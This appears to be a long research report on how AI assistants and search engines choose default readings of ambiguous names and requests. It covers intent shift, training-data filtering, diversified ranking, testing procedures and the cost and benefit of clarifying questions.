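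Requests to assistants can also lack information without containing an ambiguous word. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) gives the example of asking for parking near 72nd Street, which is hard to answer without knowing the city. In an experiment cited by *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), people asked to convey a fully specified instruction through a chat interface included all of it only 34% of the time. An assistant could fill these gaps with the most popular option too, for instance by assuming that the street is in New York.

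### Wikipedia's primary topic

Wikipedia's editors face the same choice whenever several articles could have the same title. They can give the plain name to one of them, called the primary topic, or to a disambiguation page. Wikipedia's disambiguation guideline, in a version from 2024, offers two main criteria:

- Usage: readers who search for the name are much more likely to want this topic than any other, and more likely to want it than all the others combined.
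- Long-term significance: the topic has substantially more "enduring notability and educational value" than any other with the same name.

The first is a test of intent share, with a threshold of at least 50%, and the second is a judgment about importance. They usually point to the same topic, but for "Apple" the company ranks higher on usage and the fruit on long-term significance. Under the guideline, editors resolve such conflicts through discussion, and the article titled "Apple" is about the fruit.

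Editors may consult WikiNav and page views, which record what readers do. They may also count how often a name appears in books or how many Wikipedia pages link to each article, which shows how the name is used in text. These two kinds of evidence can conflict, as in the guideline's example of "York". In books, the word usually appears as part of "New York", but people looking for New York rarely search for "York", so the article titled "York" is about the English city. A program that only counted the word's appearances would wrongly choose New York.

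The guideline also rules out what "first comes to mind" as a criterion, because that depends on where an editor lives and what they care about. An American may think first of Birmingham, Alabama, but the title "Birmingham" goes to the article on the English city, which has far more readers. A developer who sets a default by hand could also make the mistake of choosing the meaning that first comes to mind.

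Giving weight to long-term significance keeps a short burst of attention from changing which topic a title leads to, but readers who want the topic of the moment then arrive at the wrong article. Wikipedia puts a link to the other meanings at the top of the article so that these readers can easily find the right one. An assistant that followed the same rule without mentioning the alternatives would leave them worse off.

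### When an event changes what people mean

Real queries shift in this way. *Adapting to the Shifting Intent of Search Queries* (Syed, Slivkins and Mishra, 2010) gives the example of "independence day", which usually refers to the American holiday but abruptly changed meaning when a major film of that name came out. After a salmonella outbreak linked to tomatoes, people who searched for "tomato" became more likely to click on news of the outbreak and less likely to click on the Wikipedia article. *Understanding Temporal Query Dynamics* (2011) reports that people who searched for "earthquake" wanted different content after the Haitian earthquake than before it.

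What users mean by a query can change within minutes. On October 5, 2011, after the death of Apple's co-founder, "steve jobs" rose from a negligible share of Twitter searches to 15%, and searches for "apple" rose soon afterwards (*Fast Data in the Era of Big Data* (2012)). A rise in volume doesn't show which meaning people intended, but few of the extra searches can have been about the fruit. A language model's training text can't keep up with such a change, so an assistant would have to detect it by searching or from its users' behaviour.

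Syed and colleagues list signs a search engine could use to detect a change in what users mean by a query, such as a jump in its volume, more people rewording it or giving up, mentions in the news, and newer matching pages. Their method learns which result gets the most clicks and starts over when these signs suggest a change. The researchers had no access to live traffic, so they tested it in simulations, where it outperformed earlier methods when the meaning of many queries shifted.

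They also cite an estimate that about half of all searches are about news, seasonal topics or pop culture. Intent is likely to shift on these topics, but the estimate doesn't measure the share of searches whose intent had shifted at any particular time.

#### How often the order of readings changes

Whiting (2015), in *Temporal Dynamics in Information Retrieval*, measured such changes for 90,161 ambiguous names. He took the names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages and treated each listed article as a reading, leaving out those with under 10,000 views in 2014. The names had 5.8 readings on average. He then ranked each name's readings by page views and checked whether the order changed from one month to the next. To exclude trivial changes, he required more than 10% of the total interest to have moved between readings:

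> interest moved = ½ × sum, over the readings, of |share in one month − share in the next|

For example, if the town's share of views fell from 75% to 60% and the film's rose from 25% to 40%, the result would be 15%, which would be enough to count if the order had also changed.

For 70% of the names, the order never changed by this standard during the year. Most of the other 30% had between one and six changes. A swap between the second and third readings also counts as a change, so the best default changed less often than these figures suggest. A fixed default could therefore have suited most names for the whole year if it was right to begin with.

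What users meant by a name was less stable over shorter periods. For most names, it changed at least once between weekdays and weekends. "Powerplay" usually referred to an IBM product during the week and a lottery option at the weekend, but the lottery option remained the more common meaning on weekdays too while a jackpot was rolling over.

Page views are only a rough substitute for searches. Whiting cites a study in which the daily views of Wikipedia articles had an average correlation of 0.45 with Google searches for the same topics. People can also reach the article about the lottery option without typing "powerplay".

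#### A default that outlasts the event

The objection is sound while the burst lasts, but the burst also skews the data for the whole year. Suppose that 10,000 people search for "Velmouth" in the month of the film's release and 9,000 of them mean the film. In each of the next 11 months, 1,000 people search and only 200 mean the film. Over the year, 11,200 of 21,000 searches, or 53%, are about the film, although it was the more common meaning in only one month. A system that learned from the whole year's log would favor the film in the other 11 months too, when 80% of searchers meant something else. Measurements of intent therefore need a date, and recent ones should count for more.

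### How systems shape what people search for and write

Search logs also reflect the search engine's own influence. Brossard and four colleagues tracked Google searches about nanotechnology, and the suggestions Google showed as people typed, from October 2008 to September 2009. *Web searches may sacrifice accuracy for popularity* (Barncard, 2010) reports that by August 2009 "nanotechnology in medicine" was the top suggestion, although it was only the sixth most popular search on the subject, and that over the year health-related searches had overtaken those about jobs and companies.

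Brossard calls this a "reinforcing spiral". People choose a suggestion, click a highly ranked page, and so make the same suggestion more likely for others. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had no comparison group without suggestions, and public interest in medical uses might have grown anyway. The study does show that the suggestions didn't simply reflect the most common searches.

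Rankings can also change what people write, and so alter corpus share. Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2021), in *Driving the Herd*, ran competitions in which students wrote and revised documents to rank highly for a query. For example, the query "barbados" could be a request for information about the country's flag or about tourism. The researchers tried to steer the students towards one topic, either by placing a document about it at the top of the results or by adjusting the ranking formula to favour it. Both methods worked, and could even lead students to write documents irrelevant to the query.

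The students didn't know how the ranking worked, so copying the top documents was a sensible strategy. Website owners are in a similar position. If a search engine assumes that "Velmouth" means the film, owners who want visitors have a reason to write about the film, which adds to the text that later systems learn from. Website owners also have other motives, so the effect on the web is probably weaker than in a competition about rank alone.

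#### Varied interests work against the spiral

*The egalitarian effect of search engines* (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006), a preprint of work later published in PNAS, suggests that search engines don't have to make popular pages steadily more popular. It compares two simple models. If people only followed links, a site with ten times as many incoming links should get about ten times the traffic. If they only used a search engine that ranked every page in one fixed order, the same site should get about 63 times the traffic, because well-linked pages would be at the top, where people mostly click.

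Across 28,164 sites, traffic rose more slowly than the number of links, so less popular sites got more traffic than even the link-following model predicted. The researchers traced this to the variety of people's searches. Most queries match only a small fraction of the web, so a page with few links to it can still rank first among the matches. When they added realistic queries to the search model, it reproduced the data closely.

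This argument is weakest when the query is only an ambiguous name. Varied interests help less popular pages only when people express them in different words. Typing "Velmouth tide times" makes the town's pages more likely to appear. If everybody types just "Velmouth", the search engine receives the same query, however much their interests differ.

The finding may not describe today's web either. *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (2018) compared websites' traffic with their PageRank, a measure of how well linked they are. Sites with a high PageRank received the vast majority of the traffic, and those with a low one received less than their share. The two studies used different data and baselines, so they don't show that search engines became less egalitarian in between.

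### A test procedure

Because a system influences the logs it produces, testers should ask users directly where possible and use logs as a check. The steps below work for any name or phrase.

1. List the readings, using dictionaries, Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, recent news and an open question to users.
2. Ask a sample of people who made the request what they meant, and record the date and place.
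3. Give the system the bare request many times, each time in a new conversation with no stored memory of the user, and record which reading it adopts.
4. Sample passages that contain the name from web text, label the reading in each, and calculate the corpus share.
5. Compare the three shares.

Step 3 needs a rule for answers that don't simply pick one reading. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts responses into three types by whether the system asks a clarifying question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing the ambiguity. A tester can count clarifying questions separately and, for the other two types, record which reading the system chose. A stated assumption does less harm than a silent one because the user can correct it.

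Asking the system whether the name is ambiguous isn't enough. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked to judge it but overwhelmingly answered directly when asked the question itself. Models asked clarifying questions even less often when given retrieved text, so the test is worth running with web search both on and off.

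#### A worked example

All the figures in this example, which again uses "Velmouth", are invented.

| Quantity | Count | Share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who mean the town | 300 of 400 | 75% | ±4 points |
| Answers about the film | 170 of 200 | 85% | ±5 points |
| Passages about the film | 180 of 200 | 90% | ±4 points |

The margins come from the usual 95% formula for a random sample, where p is the share and n is the sample size:

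> margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The film's system share is 85% and its intent share is 25%. The gap is 60 points, far too large to come from its sampling error of about 6.5 points.

If the system can't tell who wants which reading, the share of requests it misreads is:

> 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 67.5%

If the system always chose the town, it would misread 25% of requests. The assumption hardly affects the conclusion. Even if all the system's answers about the town went to people who wanted the town, it would still misread 60% of requests, because it gives too few of those answers.

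Testing one name isn't enough to show that the system follows text, because the system's share might be close to the corpus share by coincidence. A tester should repeat the procedure for several dozen names, including some whose popular reading is also what most people mean. If the system follows text, its share for a reading should rise with the corpus share among names with similar intent shares.

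### Locating the fault

Changing the context one piece at a time can show whether the problem lies in the language model, the retriever or the index (the stored pages that the retriever searches). The table continues the invented example, with 200 answers per row.

| Request and context | Answers about the film |
|---|---|
| "Velmouth", web search off | 55% |
| "Velmouth", web search on | 85% |
| "Velmouth", with five pages about each reading supplied by the tester | 56% |
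| "Velmouth, the town", web search off | 4% |
| "Velmouth, the town", web search on | 6% |

Even without searching, the model chooses the film more often than the 25% of users who mean it. But searching adds another 30 points, which a balanced set of pages removes, so the choice of pages is the larger problem. The last two rows show that the model has information about the town and responds to a clear request for it. If the figure for "the town" had stayed high with search off, the cause would have been either missing knowledge or overshadowing, and asking for basic facts about the town could show which. The grouping prompt that Sedova and colleagues used is another way to check which reading the model favours.

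The next step is to find out whether the problem lies in the retriever or the index. A tester can search for something that only pages about the town would mention, such as the name of its harbour master. If this finds almost nothing, the index lacks suitable pages and better ranking can't help. If it finds plenty, the tester can run the retriever on a small collection with equal numbers of pages about the town and the film. If the results are still mostly about the film, the retriever's scoring favours it. If they are evenly mixed, the retriever was probably reflecting the proportions in the full index.

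Outsiders can run only part of this test on a commercial product. Many assistants list the pages they used, so a tester can count how many were about each meaning of the request, but few people outside the company can replace the index.

### How the test can mislead

An incomplete list of readings distorts the comparison. Suppose that 60 of the 300 users counted as meaning the town actually wanted a brand of boots called Velmouth, which wasn't an option on the form. The rate of misreading would change little, from 67.5% to about 70%. But always choosing the town would fail 40% of users, not the 25% measured in the test, so the test would make this simple remedy look better than it was. Asking users an open question before showing them the options would reveal the missing reading.

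An unrepresentative sample is a more serious risk, because the margin of 4 points covers only chance variation in a random sample. People who live near Velmouth, or who answer surveys for money, may differ from the people who use the system. One safeguard is to calculate how large an error would change the conclusion. Always choosing the town is better than always choosing the film if more than half of users mean the town, so the estimate of 75% would have to be at least 25 points too high to change that conclusion. With an estimate of 55%, an error of 5 points would be enough. The survey and the test of the system should also be done in the same week, since a burst of interest could change the intent share between them.

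The wording of a prompt can accidentally favor one meaning. "What is Velmouth about?" suggests a film, while "Where is Velmouth?" suggests a town. Repeating one wording 200 times tests only that wording, and all 200 responses may be identical if the system always picks its most likely answer. Using ten neutral wordings 20 times each would be more informative, but answers to the same wording tend to be similar, so the true margin of error would be wider than 5 points.

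Testers often use a language model to label the answers, and it may share the skew. If the model also associates Velmouth with the film, it might label "Velmouth is known for its haunted harbour" as being about the film, even if the system was describing the town. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) warns that people and models make arbitrary decisions when they judge responses to underspecified queries without context. It helps to give the model the full list of readings and ask which one the answer describes, with "unclear" as an option. Asking only whether the answer is correct would let an accurate account of the film pass. People should also label a random sample of the answers without seeing the model's labels. The sample should include enough answers about the town to show whether the model mislabels those more often.

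## Corrections and how well they work

A developer can correct a skewed default by changing the training text, the search results, the model or the reply. Very few published trials measure the default itself before and after a correction. Most measure something related, such as how much text a filter removes or how often a model responds with a clarifying question.

### Filtering the training text

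A filter changes corpus share only if it removes more of one reading than of the other. If it keeps a fraction k₁ of the uses with the first reading and k₂ of the uses with the second, then:

> new odds = old odds × (k₁ ÷ k₂)

Suppose that 80% of a word's uses are pornographic. A filter that keeps 5% of those and 80% of the rest lowers the pornographic share to 20%. A filter that keeps the same fraction of both leaves the share at 80%, however small that fraction is. Filtering offensive text wouldn't help with Velmouth, because reviews of a horror film aren't offensive.

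The best-documented filter is crude. The developers of C4, an English dataset made from Common Crawl, dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, such as "porn" or "sex". The list came from a search engine, which used it to keep those words out of its suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) grouped 100,000 of the dropped pages by vocabulary and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics.

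The word list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. The list also removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The program that identified the dialects was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough, but errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text.

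The list's effect on the default reading of "lesbian" is unclear. Most of the dropped pages in the sample were sexual or offensive, so the pornographic share may well have fallen. Calculating the change would require the same figures for the pages that stayed.

#### What later filters do differently

Later filters check more than single words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes how the OSCAR dataset screens pages by where they come from, using a list of about 3.7 million adult addresses from a collection that schools use to control internet access. This method keeps a health page that mentions sex, but it may miss a new pornographic site until somebody reports it.

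Toxicity classifiers are programs trained on examples of abusive text. *AboutMe* (2024) explains that quality filters score a page by its similarity to text that the developers consider good. Some recent filters use a language model to judge the page, according to *Data Caricatures* (2025). A language model can use the whole page to work out what a word means there, but its own default interpretation may also be skewed.

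In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on the same samples of Common Crawl and measured how much of the text naming real people each one removed.

| Filter | Text naming Western men | Text naming Western women |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| fastText (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.9% |
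| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.89% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Similarity to WebText, pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The toxicity classifiers removed much less than C4's list, but two of them removed text about women at three or four times the rate for men. The quality filters removed the most by far, and more of it was about men than about women. These rates don't measure how much of the text was harmful, but they show that changing filters also changes which people and subjects appear in the training data.

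Filtering seems to work best against spam. In the 2026 audit of Chinese text, CulturaX was far cleaner than the two datasets it was built from. Outsiders can rarely check how a commercial developer filtered its data. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones describe their filters only vaguely. Several, including those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, don't mention filtering harmful text.

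### Reweighting the training text

A developer can change how often training uses each kind of page instead of deleting pages. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which the developer divides the text into domains and gives each a weight. DoReMi, an earlier method, sets the weights to help the domain where the model has the most room to improve.

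Reweighting can improve a model's general performance. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted web pages by topic and found a mixture that raised average accuracy on standard tests by 2.1 percentage points over random sampling. The researchers chose the weights to raise test scores, so the result doesn't show whether the model's defaults moved closer to what users mean.

Correcting a single name by reweighting can require a drastic change. If 90% of the text about Velmouth refers to the film but only 25% of users mean the film, the odds for the film have to fall from 9:1 to 1:3. Film pages would then need 1/27 of their present weight relative to pages about towns. Applying that to all film pages would remove much of the model's knowledge of cinema and create new errors for names that people do use to mean a film. Reweighting therefore suits groups of words whose defaults are all wrong in the same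 direction. For a single name, a developer who knows what share of users mean each sense could leave the text unchanged and correct the model's prior.

### Diversifying search results

A page of search results can cover several meanings of a query, but dividing it in proportion to how many users want each meaning uses the space poorly. *Diversifying Search Results* (Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2009) explains why with the query "Flash". If 60% of users want Adobe's software, a proportional split gives it six of the ten results, but once the official Adobe page is listed, the other five add little.

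They propose choosing the set of results that gives the average user the best chance of finding at least one useful page:

> chance of success = sum, over the readings, of intent share × (1 − chance that every page fails a user with that reading)

If each page fails independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their individual chances of failing. The paper's worked example is a query with two readings, which we can call the town and the film. In it, 70% of users want the town and 30% want the film. The town's best page satisfies 50% of the users who want the town, the next two satisfy 20% and 15%, and the rest satisfy 5% each. The film has three pages that each satisfy 33% of the users who want it.

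The algorithm picks one page at a time, always taking the one that helps the most people whom the earlier pages have failed.

| Position | Page | Users it newly satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Town, best page | 70% × 0.50 = 35.0% |
| 2 | Film, first page | 30% × 0.33 = 9.9% |
| 3 | Town, second page | 35% × 0.20 = 7.0% |
| 4 | Film, second page | 20.1% × 0.33 = 6.6% |
| 5 | Film, third page | 13.5% × 0.33 = 4.4% |

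These five results satisfy 63% of users, compared with 49% for the five best pages about the town. The film gets three of the five places, although fewer people want it, because the town's remaining pages are weak. When each page fits only one meaning of the request, picking pages this way gives the best possible set. Otherwise, the chance of satisfying a user is at least 63% of what the best possible set would achieve.

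The method depends on the intent shares. Suppose the engine took them from web text instead, gave the film a 90% share, and had plenty of film pages as good as the first three. The town's best page would rank sixth instead of first.

#### Scoring a diversified ranking

An ordinary ranking score rewards an engine for putting good pages near the top, and compares the result with the best possible order. Agrawal and colleagues calculate this score once for each reading, counting pages about the other reading as bad, and then average the scores by intent share. The five results above score 0.74 for users who want the town and 0.66 for those who want the film:

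> 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.66 = 0.72

Even the best ranking usually scores below 1, because no single order is ideal for everyone.

On about 900 real queries, the method outscored three commercial search engines, but that test used the same estimates of intent to rank the results and to score them. The researchers therefore asked workers on Mechanical Turk to say which of three categories they associated with each of 200 queries and to rate the results for that category. The method still scored higher, but narrowly, with 0.869 against 0.860 for the first five results. Workers disagreed about the category for more than 70% of the queries, so most of the queries did have more than one reading. The workers hadn't typed the queries themselves, so their choices only roughly indicate what the original searchers meant.

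#### Assistants that search

An assistant that answers from retrieved pages can use a similar approach. A language model lists the possible readings, the system searches for each one, and a final check discards readings for which the pages contain no answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Verification for Ambiguous Query Disambiguation*, point out that errors in the first list can carry over into the later steps. Their system, VERDICT, uses feedback from the retriever and the answering model while drawing up the list, which also reduces the number of searches.

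Searching separately for "Velmouth town" keeps film pages from crowding out the rest. But checking whether each reading can be answered could reintroduce the skew, because a system that keeps only answerable readings will drop the town if the index has hardly any pages about it. Telling the user that the town exists and that little information is available would be more helpful.

### Training models on vague requests

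Ordinary preference training may teach models to guess what a user means instead of asking. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect this happens because raters see only the conversation so far, which makes a confident answer look better than a question. The researchers instead simulated the next turns for users who meant different things by the same question, and preferred the reply that led to good answers for all of them. This improved the match between the model's answers and the expected ones by 5% on questions with several readings.

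Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, built a larger test called VagueBench. They deleted some of the information from 4,930 complete requests to a commercial assistant, so they knew exactly what was missing. For example, a request for a five-point summary of an article became "Help me work on this article". A simulated user revealed a missing detail only if the model asked about it.

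The researchers mapped possible questions and the replies each would receive. They scored each question by how much it immediately revealed and how good the later answers were, then trained the model to ask the questions that scored higher than the alternatives at the same point in the conversation. The table shows how often one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, asked a question.

| Version | Very vague requests | Complete requests |
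|---|---|---|
| As released | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With an instruction encouraging questions | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| After training | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The instruction made the model ask questions almost as often when a request was complete as when something was missing. Training taught it to tell the two kinds of request apart. The trained model's final answers also covered more of what the users wanted, even on complete requests.

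The improvement carried over only partly to AmbigQA, whose questions are closer to the problem of ambiguous names. There the trained model responded to 16.3% of the ambiguous questions with a request for clarification, up from 1.1%. A similarly trained version of Gemma reached 34.4%. The simulated users were also more cooperative than real ones, and the researchers expect smaller gains with people who give partial answers or change the subject.

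### Using context about the user

An assistant can often find the intended reading without asking. The easiest source of clues is the conversation itself, which requires no new personal data. If a user has been planning a seaside holiday, "Velmouth" probably means the town. If the conversation contains such a clue but the model's answer doesn't reflect it, naming the type ("the town Velmouth") or using the CoDA decoding method can help.

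Location and past requests provide further evidence of what a user means, but using them intrudes more on privacy. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 users mean the town and 250 mean the film. Always choosing the town misreads 250 requests. Suppose also that 100 of the people who mean the film have asked about horror films before, and so have 30 of those who mean the town. If the assistant chooses the film for everyone with that history, it misreads 150 requests from the other people who mean the film and 30 from people who mean the town. Misreadings fall from 25% to 18%, but the assistant would have read those 30 requests correctly if it had ignored the users' history.

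Users may also get the wrong answer every time if an assistant remembers its guesses. If it guesses that a request is about a film and stores "interested in the film", later answers will follow that note. The user may then click on a film page because there is nothing else to click on, which makes the guess appear right. Developers can reduce this risk by storing only what users state, letting old inferences expire, and allowing people to see and correct them. Shared devices cause similar errors because one person's history affects another's answers.

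No trial in this literature shows how much personal history improves default readings of requests. The closest evidence is in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), which tested an assistant that prepared meals in a simulated home for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When the assistant had example profiles that included the user's own, the share of preferences it satisfied rose from 51.5% to 58.8%. With only other people's profiles, the share rose from 49.5% to 56.0%. Most of the benefit apparently came from knowing what people tend to want, which doesn't require a profile of each user.

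The words most prone to skew are often those for which keeping a record of the user would do the most harm. Working out whether someone who types *lesbienne* wants pornography or information could mean recording a guess about their sexuality. Asking the user also carries a privacy risk. Zhang, Bao and colleagues warn that developers could steer a model that asks questions into collecting personal information it doesn't need. They recommend limiting what the model may ask for, auditing questions on sensitive subjects, and giving users a clear way to decline.

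### When a question is worth its cost

If the other corrections leave the reading uncertain, the assistant can still guess, answer more than one reading, or ask. Suppose its best guess is wrong with probability m and a wrong guess costs the user c. Guessing then costs m × c on average. A question costs q every time, including when the guess would have been right. The assistant should therefore ask if:

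> m × c > q

When 25% of users mean the film, an assistant that guesses the town misreads 25% of requests (m = 25%). If recovering from a wrong answer takes 40 seconds, guessing wastes an average of 10 seconds per request, so the assistant should ask which one the user means if the user can read and answer the question in less time than that.

The rule assumes that the assistant always understands the request once the user has replied. If it would still misread a fraction r of requests after asking, the test becomes (m − r) × c > q. With r at 5%, q has to be less than 0.8. A question is also useless if every reading of the request leads to the same result, so *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) argues for asking only when the user's reply will change the result. For example, if there were two towns called Velmouth in one time zone, an assistant could give the local time without knowing which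 one the user meant.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turned this reasoning into a working system, REVOIR. It lists what the user might mean, simulates their replies to a possible question, and compares the expected result of asking with that of answering immediately. On ambiguous factual questions, methods that ask until they are fairly certain were about as accurate as REVOIR, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions when running on GPT-5.4-mini. In the simulated home, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences with example profiles. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Both tests used simulated users.

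#### Stating the assumed reading

When a reply begins "Assuming you mean the town of Velmouth", the user notices a wrong guess immediately and recovers from it faster. If 25% of guesses are wrong, and this opening takes one second to read and cuts recovery time from 40 seconds to 15, guessing takes an average of 1 + 25% × 15 = 4.75 seconds, about half the time of a 10-second question.

When users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer total exchanges, including corrections, than the other methods tested on the small Llama model.

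Stating an assumption doesn't help if the harm has already happened. For example, an assistant that has paid for a hotel in the wrong Velmouth may not get the money back. Here c is high even if the correction takes one sentence, so asking first is usually better.

#### Answering several readings

The assistant can also give a separate, labeled answer for each likely meaning of a request. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), Saparina and Lapata trained a small model to do this using only lists of acceptable answers. They rewarded it for covering more of those answers when a question was ambiguous and for leaving out extra answers when the question was clear.

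The test questions were about a passage. One was "What other state ruled it?", where several states had ruled the region at different times. The trained model gave every accepted answer to 61.0% of the ambiguous questions. The same model reached 45.5% with instructions alone, and the best result from a much larger model was 50.4%. Human judges found that the label fitted the answer in 90% of cases.

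The side effect was that the model often invented alternatives, so only 40.7% of the answers it listed for clear questions were correct. With ordinary training on example answers, 70.6% were correct on clear questions, but the model fully covered only 20.3% of the ambiguous ones. Saparina and Lapata argue that giving too many readings is safer than giving one wrong one. That seems right for a question with two or three short answers. For a name that could mean a dozen things, or for a spoken reply, asking the user which meaning they intend is probably quicker.

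### Whether models ask at the right times

Without special training, current models rarely ask clarifying questions. On the very vague VagueBench requests, GPT-5.4 asked 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. When only the purpose was missing and the other details remained, GPT-5.4's rate fell to 1.6%. Su and Cardie found rates of about 5% or lower on ambiguous factual questions, although the newest models they tested were from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation.

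A low rate of clarifying questions is not necessarily a fault, because people don't ask many either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a task seldom asked about ambiguous wording, apparently to save time. More often, they acted first and then checked whether they were right. Most of the ambiguities caused no trouble later, so asking might have had little value.

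On VagueBench, by contrast, the missing information changed the right answer by design, so the low rates are clearly a problem. The requests came from one company's assistant, and the deletions made them vaguer than the originals. The results are therefore better evidence of how models handle vague requests than of how often users make them.

It is uncertain whether more reasoning helps. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* found that models designed to reason asked for clarification more often than other models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked less often when they increased its reasoning effort, apparently because the extra reasoning went toward improving the answer rather than checking whether the request needed clarifying. The two studies used different tasks and models, so both findings could be right.

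### Whether people welcome questions

People generally like it when an assistant asks clarifying questions, if they notice them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes four studies of a health assistant that asks about the user's situation. In one early version, the questions appeared at varying points in long answers, and most participants ignored them. One participant thought they were rhetorical.

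The final version put the questions in one column and an initial answer in another. When 130 Americans compared it with an ordinary assistant on their own health questions, they preferred it for helpfulness, for understanding their goals and for fitting its answers to their situation. They had no clear preference on efficiency or on which one they would use in future. The two assistants also had different layouts, which may explain part of the preference.

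An assistant's questions can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. It then gave everyone one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
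|---|---|---|
| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average reading time | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Acceptance rose by similar amounts for sound and flawed answers, so people hadn't become better at telling them apart. Of the people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a flawed answer when a question had covered the flawed part, compared with 43% when none had. Someone who had just said they wanted a professional installer might see one in the recommendation and overlook the late date.

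The answers in the question group also reflected what people had said, which may explain some of the extra acceptance. Still, the result matters for ambiguous names, because users who confirm that they mean the scientist Michael Jordan may then be less likely to notice a fact about the basketball player in the answer. Satisfaction scores would not reveal this, so a trial of clarifying questions also needs to count the errors that people accept.

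### What each correction needs to know

The corrections need different kinds of information, and a mistake in that information does different kinds of damage.

| What the developer or system must know | Corrections that depend on it | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The intent share of each reading | Adjusting the model's prior, reweighting text to match intent, intent-aware ranking | One skew replaces another |
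| Something about the person | Using location or history | The same user gets the wrong reading repeatedly |
| That the request is ambiguous, and what it could mean | Stating the assumed reading, answering several, asking whenever a request is ambiguous | Needless questions, clutter or missing readings |
| Which text or reading is unacceptable | Content filters, Google's rule for sexual words | Harmless text disappears, or people can't find what they wanted |

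The last row requires a value judgement, and more data about users can't settle it.

Ambiguity can be detected without surveying users, but detecting it isn't enough to decide when to ask for clarification. Most of the models Su and Cardie tested recognised a majority of the ambiguous questions, often 60–80%, but were noticeably worse at recognising clear ones. An assistant that asked whenever it detected ambiguity would therefore interrupt many people unnecessarily. Even a perfect detector would flag some ambiguous questions that nearly everyone means the same way.

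The rule for when to ask a clarifying question also requires an estimate of what users mean, but a rough estimate is enough. If a misreading is four times as bad as an extra question, the assistant should ask whenever more than 25% of users mean something other than its best guess. An estimate of 40% leads to the right decision even if the true figure is 30%. Using the same estimate to adjust the model's prior would make the odds of the less common reading 56% too high.
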